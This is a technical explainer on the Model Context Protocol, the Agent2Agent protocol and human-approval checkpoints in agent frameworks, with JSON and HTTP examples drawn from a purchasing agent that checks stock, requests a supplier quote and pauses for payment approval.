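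A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) defines tools as functions the model can call, resources as read-only data with an address, and prompts as reusable templates for instructions. The stock server might offer `check_stock` as a tool, the list of approved suppliers as a resource, and the steps of the monthly reorder as a prompt.

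### A stock lookup, message by message

Before the model can call `check_stock`, the host has to find out that it exists. The client sends the server a request with the method `tools/list`, and the server returns its tool definitions:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "check_stock",
        "description": "Return the number of units of an item in the warehouse.",
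        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "item": {"type": "string", "description": "Catalogue number"}
          },
          "required": ["item"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The message follows JSON-RPC, a convention in which every request has an ID and the reply repeats it. The `inputSchema` is a JSON Schema, like the `parameters` field in OpenAI's format, so the host can easily convert the definition into the format its model accepts. The host then adds the definition to the context.

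When the manager asks for chargers, the model outputs an ordinary tool call that names `check_stock` and the item CHG-65W. The host decides whether to allow it. If it does, the client sends this request, shown here without some metadata:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "check_stock",
    "arguments": {"item": "CHG-65W"}
  }
}
```

The server looks up the item and replies:

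```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "{\"units\": 3}"}],
    "structuredContent": {"units": 3},
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host appends the result to the context, and the loop continues as it would with any other tool. The context doesn't need to indicate that the result came through MCP.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes errors the model can probably fix from those it probably can't. If a request is malformed or names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error, which the client may keep from the model. If an argument is wrong, such as "65W charger" instead of a catalogue number, the server returns a normal result with `isError` set to true and an explanation. Clients should pass this explanation to the model so it can correct the call.

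Tool names only have to be unique within a server. If the stock server and the supplier's server both offer a tool called `search`, the host has to tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix to each name.

### Local and remote servers

MCP defines two standard transports, or ways to carry these messages. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of transports specifies that a message means the same thing on both.

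The first, stdio, is for servers on the user's computer. The client starts the server as a separate program, and they communicate through the server's standard input and output, with one JSON message per line. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the server must not print anything else to its standard output, since a stray debugging message could corrupt the exchange, but it can write logs to a separate error stream.

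The host usually starts the local servers listed in a configuration file. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists the locations of these files for Claude Desktop, Codex, VS Code and other applications, and uses them to find agents that employees have installed without permission. Some projects also include their own configuration file, so opening a code repository can add servers that the user's profile doesn't list.

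The second transport, Streamable HTTP, is for servers that run independently, often on another company's machines. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to accept messages at a single web address, each in its own HTTP request. The server can reply with one JSON object, or with a stream of progress updates followed by the final result.

If the stream breaks before the result arrives, the request is lost. Earlier versions of the protocol let a client reconnect and collect the messages it had missed. The July revision removed this, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), and the client now has to send the call again with a new ID. Repeating `check_stock` is harmless, but repeating `pay_supplier` could pay the supplier twice, because the first payment may already have gone through and the new ID makes the second request look like a separate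 one. A payment tool therefore needs its own idempotency key. The quote number can serve as that key if the server refuses to pay the same quote twice.

### The same call before and after July 2026

MCP was first designed for local servers, where keeping a connection open is easy. Doing so is harder on the web, and Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* describes the need for a lasting, stateful connection as one of the main criticisms of the protocol.

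In the previous version, of November 2025, a client had to open a session before it could look up the chargers. In simplified form, its first request was:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","method":"initialize","id":1,
 "params":{"clientInfo":{"name":"purchasing-app","version":"1.0"},
           "capabilities":{},
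           "protocolVersion":"2025-11-25"}}
```

The server could reply with a session ID, and the client confirmed that it was ready. Every later request then had to carry the ID:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Session-Id: 52c7-stock-9e1d

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":2,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"check_stock","arguments":{"item":"CHG-65W"}}}
```

In the July 2026 version, the client can make the call straight away:

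```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: check_stock

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{
   "name":"check_stock",
   "arguments":{"item":"CHG-65W"},
   "_meta":{
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":{"name":"purchasing-app","version":"1.0"},
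     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{}}}}
```

Suppose the company runs three copies of its stock server behind a load balancer, a program that spreads requests among them. Under the old version, only the copy that had opened the session could interpret the second request. The load balancer had to keep sending that client to the same copy, or the copies had to share a store of sessions. Now any copy can handle any request, because each request contains everything the server needs to interpret it.

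Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of the base protocol requires clients to repeat the protocol version and their capabilities in the `_meta` field of every request, and a server must reject a request without them. The example in Model Context Protocol's (2026) release post of 28 July omits both, so a developer who copies it will get an error from a server that follows the final specification. The client's name and version are optional, and servers should not use them for security decisions because nobody verifies them.

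A client can send a `server/discover` request to learn what a server supports before calling it, and every server must be able to answer. Clients also use the request to check whether a server is still on an older version. Many connections will stay on the old version for some time. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains that the client in the official TypeScript library uses the old handshake by default, so developers who update the library don't get the new protocol until they turn it on.

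The maintainers don't intend to make a change this disruptive again. When they announced the MCP release candidate, they promised to wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before removing it. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets out a plan for two releases a year.

### Handles in place of sessions

Some tools still need to remember things between calls. If an agent builds an order line by line, for instance, the server has to know which order each line belongs to. A server could previously tie the order to the session. Now a tool returns an identifier, called a handle, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument:

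```text
create_order  {"supplier": "SUP-014"}
              returns order_id "ord_a1b2c3"

add_line      {"order_id": "ord_a1b2c3", "item": "CHG-65W", "quantity": 40}
```

The server stores the order under that identifier and looks it up on each call. Model Context Protocol reports that this works better than a hidden session, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. This is based on the maintainers' experience, and they give no measurements. An orchestrator can also create an order and give its identifier to a subagent, even if the subagent uses a different connection.

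But the model now has to keep track of the handle. If an orchestrator leaves the order number out of a subagent's task, the subagent can't find the order. A handoff filter that removes all tool calls from the history, like the one OpenAI supplies, would remove the handle too. The Model Context Protocol specification suggests that servers return a clear error for an unknown or expired handle so that the model can create a new one. This is fine for an abandoned shopping basket, but if the old order has already gone to the supplier, the model could buy the chargers twice by creating a new one.

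The loss of sessions also limits how a server can guide an agent through a process. The list of tools may depend on the caller's permissions, but it must not change because of earlier calls on the connection. The company therefore can't hide `pay_supplier` until the agent has obtained a quote. The tool has to be visible from the start and reject any payment without a valid quote number, which is also the safer design.

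### Routing headers and cached tool lists

The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers in the new request repeat information from its body so that programs between the client and the server can handle the request without reading the body. A company gateway could allow any number of `check_stock` calls, for example, but limit `pay_supplier` to five an hour. Servers can also ask clients to copy particular arguments into headers. If `check_stock` had a `warehouse` argument, the load balancer could use it to send each request to the right region. Servers should not do this with passwords or personal data, because every program along the way can read the headers.

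A gateway that looks only at headers depends on the server to compare them with the body. Without that check, the gateway could let through a request with `check_stock` in its header, and the server could then run `pay_supplier` from its body. The specification requires servers to reject such mismatches.

Clients can also cache the tool list instead of requesting it repeatedly. In the stock server's reply, `ttlMs` is 300,000 milliseconds, so the client can treat the list as fresh for five minutes. The `cacheScope` value `private` stops shared intermediaries from storing the list, which matters if different users have access to different tools. Clients that need to know about changes sooner can subscribe to notifications.

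Servers should also return their tools in the same order each time. Model providers often charge less for the beginning of a prompt if it matches the beginning of one they recently processed. Tool definitions usually come near the beginning, so reordering them can make the host pay full price for everything after the change.

### Long jobs and interactive results

A normal tool call keeps the client waiting until the result arrives. That works for a database lookup, but not if `recount_stock` asks the warehouse staff to count the chargers by hand. For such cases there is the Tasks extension, an optional addition to the core protocol. If the client has declared support for it, the server can reply to the call with a receipt:

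```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "task",
    "taskId": "task_8f21c0",
    "status": "working",
    "createdAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 86400000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 60000
  }
}
```

The client then checks the status with `tasks/get`, in this case once a minute. A two-hour count requires about 120 short requests, which ordinary code can send without calling the model. When the count is finished, the reply contains the result. The server must store the task before it sends the receipt, so the client can crash, restart and continue with the same task ID, as Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* explains. If the server needs information from the user during the task, it includes the question in a status reply, and the client sends the answer with `tasks/update`.

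A client can ask to cancel a task, but the server doesn't have to stop, so a payment may go through after the user has pressed "cancel". Vaswani (2026) points out in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* that a task counts as completed even if the tool returned `isError: true`. The status `failed` covers only protocol errors, so a client that checks only the status would report a failed recount as a success.

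Tasks first appeared in the November 2025 version as an experimental part of the core protocol. Clients had to request a task explicitly and hold a connection open whenever the server needed input, which defeated much of the purpose of tasks. The July revision also dropped the method for listing tasks because, without sessions, the protocol offered no natural way to determine which tasks a client should see.

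Another extension, MCP Apps, lets a tool return an interactive interface instead of plain text. A tool that compares suppliers could show the manager a table of six quotes with a button beside each. The server supplies the interface as a web page, and the host displays it in a sandboxed frame, isolated from the rest of the application. Tools declare their interfaces in advance, so the host can inspect them before anything runs. When a click triggers an action, the request goes through the host, which can apply the same approval rules it uses for the model's calls. When Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the extension in January, ChatGPT, Claude, Goose and VS Code already supported it.

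The July revision deprecated three older features. Roots lets a client give the server a list of directories to work in, but tool arguments or server settings can do the same job. Sampling lets a server request text from the host's model. A server that needs a model should now call a provider directly, so its operator has to arrange and pay for access. Logging sends a server's log messages to the client, and standard logging tools replace it. All three features still work, but new software shouldn't adopt them.

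### What MCP leaves to the host

MCP standardises how the host reaches `pay_supplier`, but not when the model may use it. Two hosts can connect to the same server and follow the specification, yet one can require the manager's approval before every payment while the other pays automatically. The table lists the main rules in the Model Context Protocol specification.

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Choosing which of a server's tools the model sees | None |
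| Making clear to the user which tools the model has | Host SHOULD |
| Giving a person the chance to refuse a call | Host SHOULD |
| Showing the user the arguments before a call | Client SHOULD |
| Distrusting a tool's labels for its own behaviour, such as "read-only", unless the server is trusted | Client MUST |
| Validating arguments and controlling access | Server MUST |

MCP's mandatory rules mostly apply to the server, and its rules about the user are recommendations. The bank that writes the payment server can't tell from a request whether anyone approved it. If the bank wants to be sure that a person consented to a payment, it has to obtain that consent itself, outside the host's control. Likewise, the payment tool still has to enforce the $2,000 limit, because MCP doesn't.

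This freedom is useful because a coding assistant that asked for permission before reading each file would be tedious, and one rule could hardly suit both file reading and bank transfers. But it also means that users can learn little about how safely an application uses its tools from the fact that it supports MCP.

### How widely developers use MCP

In July 2026, the main MCP software libraries had close to 500 million downloads a month, according to the project's release post. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year, and counted more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 people have contributed to the project. The downloads show that a lot of software depends on MCP, but they are a poor measure of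 the number of users, because automated systems often download a library again each time they set up a new machine.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is the most detailed study of what people connect through MCP. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Human reviewers agreed with these labels 81% of the time.

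Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, based on the 3,854 servers with download data, although Stein's abstract describes this as a share of usage. Only 36% of the tools developers had published were action tools. The calculation also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading files and three for changing them, each installation adds three action tools and one reading tool to the count, even if the agent only ever reads. The figures therefore measure what people are enabling agents to do rather than what the agents actually do. They also leave out most remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots.

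Even so, the change is large, and it also appears in servers published by registered companies, where the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Payment tools are a smaller category, but the number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

General-purpose tools weaken a host's control over individual actions. A host can require approval for `pay_supplier` by name. But if the agent pays through the bank's website, it uses the same `browser_click` tool to check the balance and to confirm the transfer, so the host has to work out from the page which action the agent is taking. Stein similarly argues that narrow tools are easier to govern because their uses and risks are clear.

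### The cost in context

The main practical objection to MCP is that tool descriptions fill the context. The servers in Stein's study have about nine tools each, so a host connected to ten of them has about 92 tools. That is more than four times the number OpenAI recommends offering at the start of a turn. If each definition takes 200 tokens, the model has to process 18,400 tokens of definitions at every step, or 368,000 over a 20-step run, most of them for tools the agent never calls.

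Tool results take up space in the context too. Suppose the manager asks which of 200 items are running low. The agent would have to call `check_stock` 200 times, and at 100 tokens for each call and its result, that adds 20,000 tokens to the context. If the agent can write and run code, it can use a short script to check all 200 items and print only the six that are low.

Critics argue that an agent with a command line often doesn't need MCP. Common programs such as `git` appear often in training data, so models can use them without a definition in the context. The agent can read an unfamiliar program's help text when needed. It can also chain programs so that intermediate results never reach the model.

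The arithmetic is correct, but much of it applies only to hosts that load every tool and put every result in the context, which MCP doesn't require. A host can let the model search for tools. Researchers have tested this on large collections, and *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites one benchmark, MCP-Zero, with 2,797 tools. However, an agent may not search for a tool it doesn't know about. Prompt caching lowers the price of repeated tool definitions, but they still take up space in the context, and the model still has to choose among them.

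A better-designed server can also return less data. The company could add a `list_low_stock` tool so that the agent can answer the manager's question with one call. For a large document, a tool can return a link to a resource instead of the full text.

The host can also combine code with MCP by letting the model write a script that calls MCP tools and returns only the final answer. The 200 stock lookups then stay out of the context, but each one still passes through the client, where the host can check the tool name and arguments. With an unrestricted command line, the host can check only the text of the command, so it can miss a payment that a script makes among 200 harmless lookups. The browser is also a general-purpose tool and has the same control problem.

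The objection is strongest for a programmer working alone on a computer that already has the right programs and logins. MCP is also most popular in this kind of work, since software development accounts for 90% of the server downloads in Stein's study. Many of those installations may offer little that a command line wouldn't. The objection is weaker for the purchasing agent, which runs in an office manager's application, reaches systems that belong to a supplier and a bank, and spends money. A few narrow tools add perhaps a thousand tokens to each step, which is worth it for a payment tool that the host can recognise by name and the bank can restrict.

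## A2A: passing tasks between independent agents

So far the supplier has offered only a tool, `get_quote`, but real orders often need more discussion. The supplier may ask for the delivery date, suggest a different charger, or wait a day for its warehouse to confirm the stock, and it may run its own agent to handle this. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, is a standard way for the buyer's agent to give the supplier's agent a task and track it until it finishes.

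### Why the other agent's work stays hidden

A developer who builds an orchestrator and its subagents can read everything they write and change their instructions. A buyer can't do either with a supplier's agent. The supplier won't want to reveal the lowest price it would accept or which other customers are waiting for the same stock, and the buyer won't want to reveal its $2,000 spending limit. A2A therefore covers only what passes between the two agents. They work together using the skills they advertise and the information they exchange, without access to each other's plans, memory or tools. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this principle opaque execution.

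In A2A, the purchasing agent is the client agent and the supplier's agent is the remote agent. These roles apply only to one exchange, so if the supplier's agent requests a delivery date from a courier's agent, it is the client agent in that exchange. The supplier's agent may look up stock through an MCP server, or it may be a script with a price list and no language model. The buyer can't tell which, because both could send the same messages.

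The buyer also can't see what the supplier's agent does with the request. The same is true of an MCP server that another company runs. The host decides whether to call the server, but it can't inspect the server's code or find out what happens to the catalogue numbers it sends. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) overstates the difference between A2A and MCP for such servers when it describes MCP servers as tool providers under the host's full control. Both protocols let companies keep their systems private. A2A differs in being designed for a receiving agent that may ask questions, take time to finish, or decline the task.

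### Finding the supplier's agent and logging in

Lotfi and colleagues divide an exchange into discovery, authentication, initiation, execution, interruption and termination. For discovery, the client agent fetches an Agent Card, a JSON document that the remote agent's operator normally publishes at a fixed path on its website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. An abridged card for the supplier might look like this:

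```json
{
  "name": "SUP-014 Sales Agent",
  "description": "Quotes prices and delivery dates for office electronics.",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "https://agent.sup014.example/a2a",
     "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"},
    {"url": "https://agent.sup014.example/old",
     "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "0.3"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
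  "securitySchemes": {
    "customerLogin": {"httpAuthSecurityScheme": {"scheme": "Bearer"}}
  },
  "skills": [
    {"id": "quote", "name": "Price quote",
     "description": "Gives a binding price for a quantity and delivery date.",
     "tags": ["prices", "delivery"],
     "examples": ["Quote for 40 laptop chargers by Friday"]}
  ]
}
```

`supportedInterfaces` lists the addresses where the agent accepts requests, in the supplier's order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. The entries under `capabilities` are binding, so if a card doesn't declare streaming, the agent must refuse a request to stream. A2A has no fixed vocabulary for skills. One supplier may list "quotes" and another "pricing", so a model or a developer's routing rules must decide whether a skill fits the job. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, compares a skill's example requests to product copy, since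 other agents may read them when choosing where to send work.

A client needs to know the supplier's web address before it can fetch the card, although supporters of A2A often describe agents discovering each other. Operators can also list their cards in a registry, but the second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* points out that A2A doesn't define a standard one. This is no problem for the office manager, whose company already keeps a list of approved suppliers. An agent looking for a supplier nobody there has heard of would need some kind of search engine.

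The card also describes how the client logs in. In this case, the client uses a bearer token, a secret string that it includes with each request and that the remote agent must check every time. The client gets the token outside A2A, for instance when the two companies open an account. After logging in, the client may be able to fetch an extended card with more skills, such as quoting the company's contract price.

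The sample card in the A2A specification puts the login requirements in a field called `security`, but the specification's definition of the card uses a different name for that field, as does Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. If developers copy the sample, software that ignores unknown fields, as A2A recommends, would miss the login requirements.

### A quote, message by message

The purchasing agent's model doesn't have to know any of this. Its framework can present the supplier's agent as a tool called `ask_supplier` and turn each call into an A2A request. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, developers can swap a local agent for a remote one without changing the code that calls it. The first request might be:

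```http
POST /a2a/message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: agent.sup014.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer 9f2c...

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{"text": "Please quote for 40 units of CHG-65W."}]
  }
}
```

A message is one communication in either direction, and a part is a piece of its content: text, a file, a link to a file, or structured data. The role `ROLE_USER` means the message comes from the client's side, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

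The supplier's agent could simply reply with a message. *Life of a Task*, a guide to the protocol, describes such replies as typical of immediate, self-contained interactions, which would include asking whether the supplier sells chargers. For longer work, the agent creates a task, a unit of work with an ID and a state. Here it needs to know the delivery date before it can give a price, so it returns this:

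```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-7f3",
    "contextId": "ctx-52",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "msg-2",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [{"text": "When do you need the chargers?"}]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The purchasing agent may find the answer in its context, or it may have to ask the manager. It then sends another message, "By Friday 11 December", with `task-7f3` in the `taskId` field. The supplier's agent resumes the task and returns the quote:

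```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-7f3",
    "contextId": "ctx-52",
    "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
    "artifacts": [{
      "artifactId": "quote-1",
      "name": "Quote Q-118",
      "parts": [{
        "data": {"quote": "Q-118", "item": "CHG-65W", "quantity": 40,
                 "total": 1840, "currency": "USD",
                 "deliverBy": "2026-12-11"},
        "mediaType": "application/json"
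      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The quote is an artifact, A2A's term for an output of a task. Agents should put results in artifacts because a client that loses its connection may miss some messages, and the remote agent doesn't have to save them all. If the supplier's agent mentions a $200 delivery charge only in a progress message, the purchasing agent may never see it.

The table lists the states a task can be in. The protocol also has a value for an unknown state.

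| State | Example in the purchase |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The supplier's agent has acknowledged the request |
| Working | It is checking stock and prices |
| Input required | It needs a delivery date |
| Authorization required | It needs permission to look up the buyer's contract prices |
| Completed | The quote is ready |
| Failed | The price database is down |
| Canceled | The buyer withdrew the request in time |
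| Rejected | The supplier doesn't deliver to the buyer's address |

The last four states are final. "Completed" means only that the supplier's agent has marked the work as finished. A2A has no state for the buyer accepting the result, so the purchasing agent has to check the quote against its request. It then has to pay another way, such as through the bank's MCP server, because A2A doesn't include payments. Google Cloud and PayPal are working on a separate protocol for authorising payments.

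A finished task accepts no more messages. If the manager decides to buy 50 chargers instead, the purchasing agent starts a new task and includes the old `contextId`, which groups related tasks and messages. The supplier's agent may use this ID to retrieve the earlier conversation, and then "the same again, but 50" would be enough. But operators can decide how long to keep conversations, so repeating the item and date is safer.

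As in MCP, repeating a request after a lost reply can duplicate an order. The supplier's agent may use the message ID to recognise a repeat, but A2A doesn't require it to. Before placing orders this way, a company should find out whether the supplier's agent discards duplicates.

### Following a task that takes days

Suppose the supplier needs two days to confirm its stock. The A2A specification contradicts itself about when the remote agent must reply to the client. One passage requires an immediate reply, while another requires the agent to wait until the task finishes or needs input, unless the client has set `returnImmediately` to true. Ghumare follows the second passage and considers this default the most likely reason that calls to agents time out. For slow jobs, clients should set the option explicitly.

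The client can then check the task at intervals, which is called polling. This works behind most firewalls because the client opens every connection, but checking every five minutes for two days takes 576 requests. With streaming, the client keeps a connection open and receives each change as it happens. If the connection breaks, the client can resubscribe and get the task's current state. Streaming is useful when somebody is watching the screen, but a connection is unlikely to stay open for two days.

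For a job that long, a webhook is usually best. The client gives the remote agent a web address, and the remote agent sends a request there whenever the task changes. This takes only a few requests, and the buyer's framework can save the run and stop until a notification arrives.

Webhooks need more setup, because the buyer must run a server that the supplier can reach and must check the credentials on each notification. The supplier's agent must try to deliver each update at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures or send the same update twice. A careful client therefore ignores duplicates and still polls occasionally. A malicious client could register an address inside the supplier's network to make the supplier's server send requests there, so agents should refuse private addresses.

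### What version 1.0 changed

A2A's first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. It defines three equivalent forms of each operation. To send a message, the client calls `SendMessage` in either JSON-RPC, the message format MCP uses, or gRPC, a system for calling functions on other machines using compact binary messages. In the REST form, which uses ordinary web requests, the client posts to `/message:send`, as the purchasing agent did. An agent can support one or more of these forms. Ghumare recommends REST for easy debugging, JSON-RPC for reaching the most clients, and gRPC for agents within one cluster of machines.

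Multiple forms and signed cards were at least partly available before version 1.0, although the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists them among that version's additions. The Java library for version 0.3 already supported all three forms, according to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released*. Cards could also carry signatures in 0.3, but version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check them.

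The changes to the message format were more disruptive. Version 1.0 renamed the state `working` to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`, for example, and removed the `kind` field that had identified each type of content, so software written for 0.3 can't read the new messages. A2A now gives each interface its own version number, which *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* describes as an aid to backward compatibility. The supplier's card above offers version 1.0 at one address and 0.3 at another. Clients must send their version with every request, and agents treat a request without one as 0.3. Several examples in the specification leave the version out, so a developer who copies one and sends it to an agent that supports only 1.0 will get an error.

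Software took months to catch up with A2A 1.0. The JavaScript library reached 1.0 in July 2026. MuleSoft, whose products connect business systems, moved its A2A connector from 0.3 to 1.0 in August and warned customers to update their applications before upgrading.

A card's signature covers everything in the card, including the skills, login requirements and addresses, except the signatures themselves. The signer puts the JSON into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, and signs the result with a private key. Without the standard form, two programs could write the same card slightly differently and the signature would no longer match. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has replaced the supplier's address with their own, the check fails.

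Operators don't have to sign their cards, and the specification only recommends that clients check signatures. A valid signature shows that the card hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it, but it doesn't show whether the buyer should trust that holder. The signature also doesn't cover the messages and artifacts the agent later sends.

### When an MCP tool is simpler

*MCP vs A2A in 2026* explains the two standards with a common analogy, a repair shop where the mechanic uses diagnostic equipment through MCP and the customer talks to the shop manager through A2A. The analogy describes typical uses well, but a supplier could just as well put its agent behind an MCP tool called `request_quote`. The A2A Project's 2025 comparison, *a2a and mcp*, argued that A2A allows more dynamic and stateful interactions than tool calls usually do. MCP's Tasks extension has since narrowed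 the gap, because a tool call can now run for two days and request a delivery date before it finishes.

For an ordinary quote, the MCP tool is simpler. Its schema can require the item, the quantity and the delivery date, so the supplier never has to ask for the date. The host can also use the tool's name, `request_quote`, to decide whether to allow the call. In A2A, the request is often a sentence, and the client uses the same `SendMessage` operation to request a price or place an order. A company that wants to require approval for orders but not for quotes would have to examine the text or give its framework separate tools for the two.

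A2A is simpler when the buyer can't specify the job in advance. Suppose the manager wants equipment for a new office with 30 desks. The supplier's agent may need to ask about the budget, propose substitutes and produce several documents. It would be hard to write a schema for that conversation. A2A already has standard ways to ask a question, refuse a job, continue an earlier conversation and return several results. Version 1.0 also lets clients list their tasks, so a client that has lost its task IDs can recover the work. MCP dropped its equivalent for listing tasks in July 2026.

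*A2A vs MCP*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends that most small projects start with MCP and ignore A2A until they have a real boundary between agents. This is sensible, since subagents inside one framework don't need A2A, and a supplier with a fixed price list doesn't need a conversation. Larger systems may well use both, with the buyer's agent contacting the supplier's agent through A2A and the supplier's agent checking its warehouse through MCP.

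### Earlier languages for agents

Researchers designed languages for software agents long before large language models existed. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the early 1990s, labelled each message with its purpose, such as asking or telling. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, also defined its message types in formal logic. An agent that informed another of a fact was supposed to believe it and to intend the other agent to believe it. Critics objected that nobody could check from outside what a program believed. Agents also needed a shared vocabulary for the content of their messages. A2A mostly avoids these problems by standardising the format of messages and the states of a task, and leaving their meaning to natural language or private agreement. Two suppliers' quotes could therefore both be valid A2A even if only one included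 tax in its `total`. A Cisco engineer quoted in the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) calls A2A a "syntactic layer" and sees room for richer semantics. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, a more recent alternative, merged into A2A in August 2025.

### Who uses A2A

Announcements about A2A usually give the number of organisations that support it. The Linux Foundation reported more than 150 in April 2026, up from just over 50 a year earlier. In the same month, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) put the number at over 100, while *MCP vs A2A in 2026* dates the 150 figure to July 2025. An organisation can also support a standard without using it. The Linux Foundation reported production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but didn't name any users.

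In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter gives a first-hand account of how Eon, a cloud data company, used A2A in its internal assistant, Buzz. Buzz consists of several specialist agents. When three of them had to move out of the main program, the engineers put them behind A2A instead of designing a separate interface for each. Schifter reports that the protocol didn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. Production use then exposed three more problems, but the team would still choose A2A. Because the specialists belonged to the same assistant, Eon's experience provides little evidence of how well A2A works between companies that keep their agents' workings secret from each other.

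Huawei uses A2A across company boundaries. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and agents inside apps. Celia can pass a long-running job to an app's agent. Tencent's WeChat is integrating with Celia and other phone makers' assistants so that users can send messages and start calls through them. The foundation says A2A is running in production on mobile platforms but gives no figures for users or completed tasks.

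Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services let customers build or host A2A agents. This makes A2A easier to adopt but doesn't show how many customers use it. Lumar's *A2A agent card* lists SAP, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Cisco and IBM as having only announced support, unlike these three platforms. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A.

Lumar also found no Agent Card on the open web whose publisher it could verify, although website logs show agents requesting the standard address. A search of the open web would miss cards shared only with business partners, and a supplier might well prefer to show its card only to approved customers.

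## How a run is paused for human approval

The supplier has quoted $1,840, and the company wants the office manager to approve the payment before the agent makes it. The developer therefore adds an approval gate, a point where the run stops until a person or an automated reviewer allows the next action. The manager might answer within a minute or be away until Wednesday.

When a run needs human approval, frameworks save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the run's state, and stop the program. If the program kept running while it waited, a server restart or software update would lose that state. When the answer arrives, any machine that can read the checkpoint can continue the run.

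A checkpoint restores the program's state but doesn't undo its effects on other systems. If the agent placed an order just before it paused, and the restarted program repeats its last few lines, it will place a second order.

### Pausing inside a step in LangGraph

In LangGraph, the developer calls a function named `interrupt()` wherever the run should pause. The run also needs a checkpointer, which writes the state to storage, and a thread ID, which lets the framework find the right checkpoint later. This step places an order and then asks about the payment, and it contains a bug:

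```python
def order_and_pay(state):
    place_order("Q-118")
    answer = interrupt("Pay SUP-014 $1,840 for quote Q-118?")
    if answer == "approve":
        pay_supplier("Q-118")
    return {"answer": answer}
```

1. When the run reaches `interrupt()`, the function raises an exception, a signal that ends the step early.
2. LangGraph catches the exception, saves the state and returns the question to the application, which shows it to the manager.
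3. The run stops, with no time limit.
4. When the manager answers, the application calls the graph again with the same thread ID and `Command(resume="approve")`.
5. LangGraph runs the step again from its first line. This time `interrupt()` returns "approve" instead of pausing, and the code below it makes the payment.

`place_order` therefore runs twice, and the supplier may send 80 chargers. The payment comes after the interrupt, so it runs once. LangGraph has to restart the step because the exception ended the function, and the checkpoint doesn't record a position inside a function. LangChain advises developers to put side effects after the interrupt or in a separate step. Anything before the interrupt should be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

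Moving `place_order` below the interrupt fixes the bug, but the payment still needs an idempotency key. If the server crashes after the bank accepts the payment but before LangGraph records that the step has finished, a retry repeats the payment.

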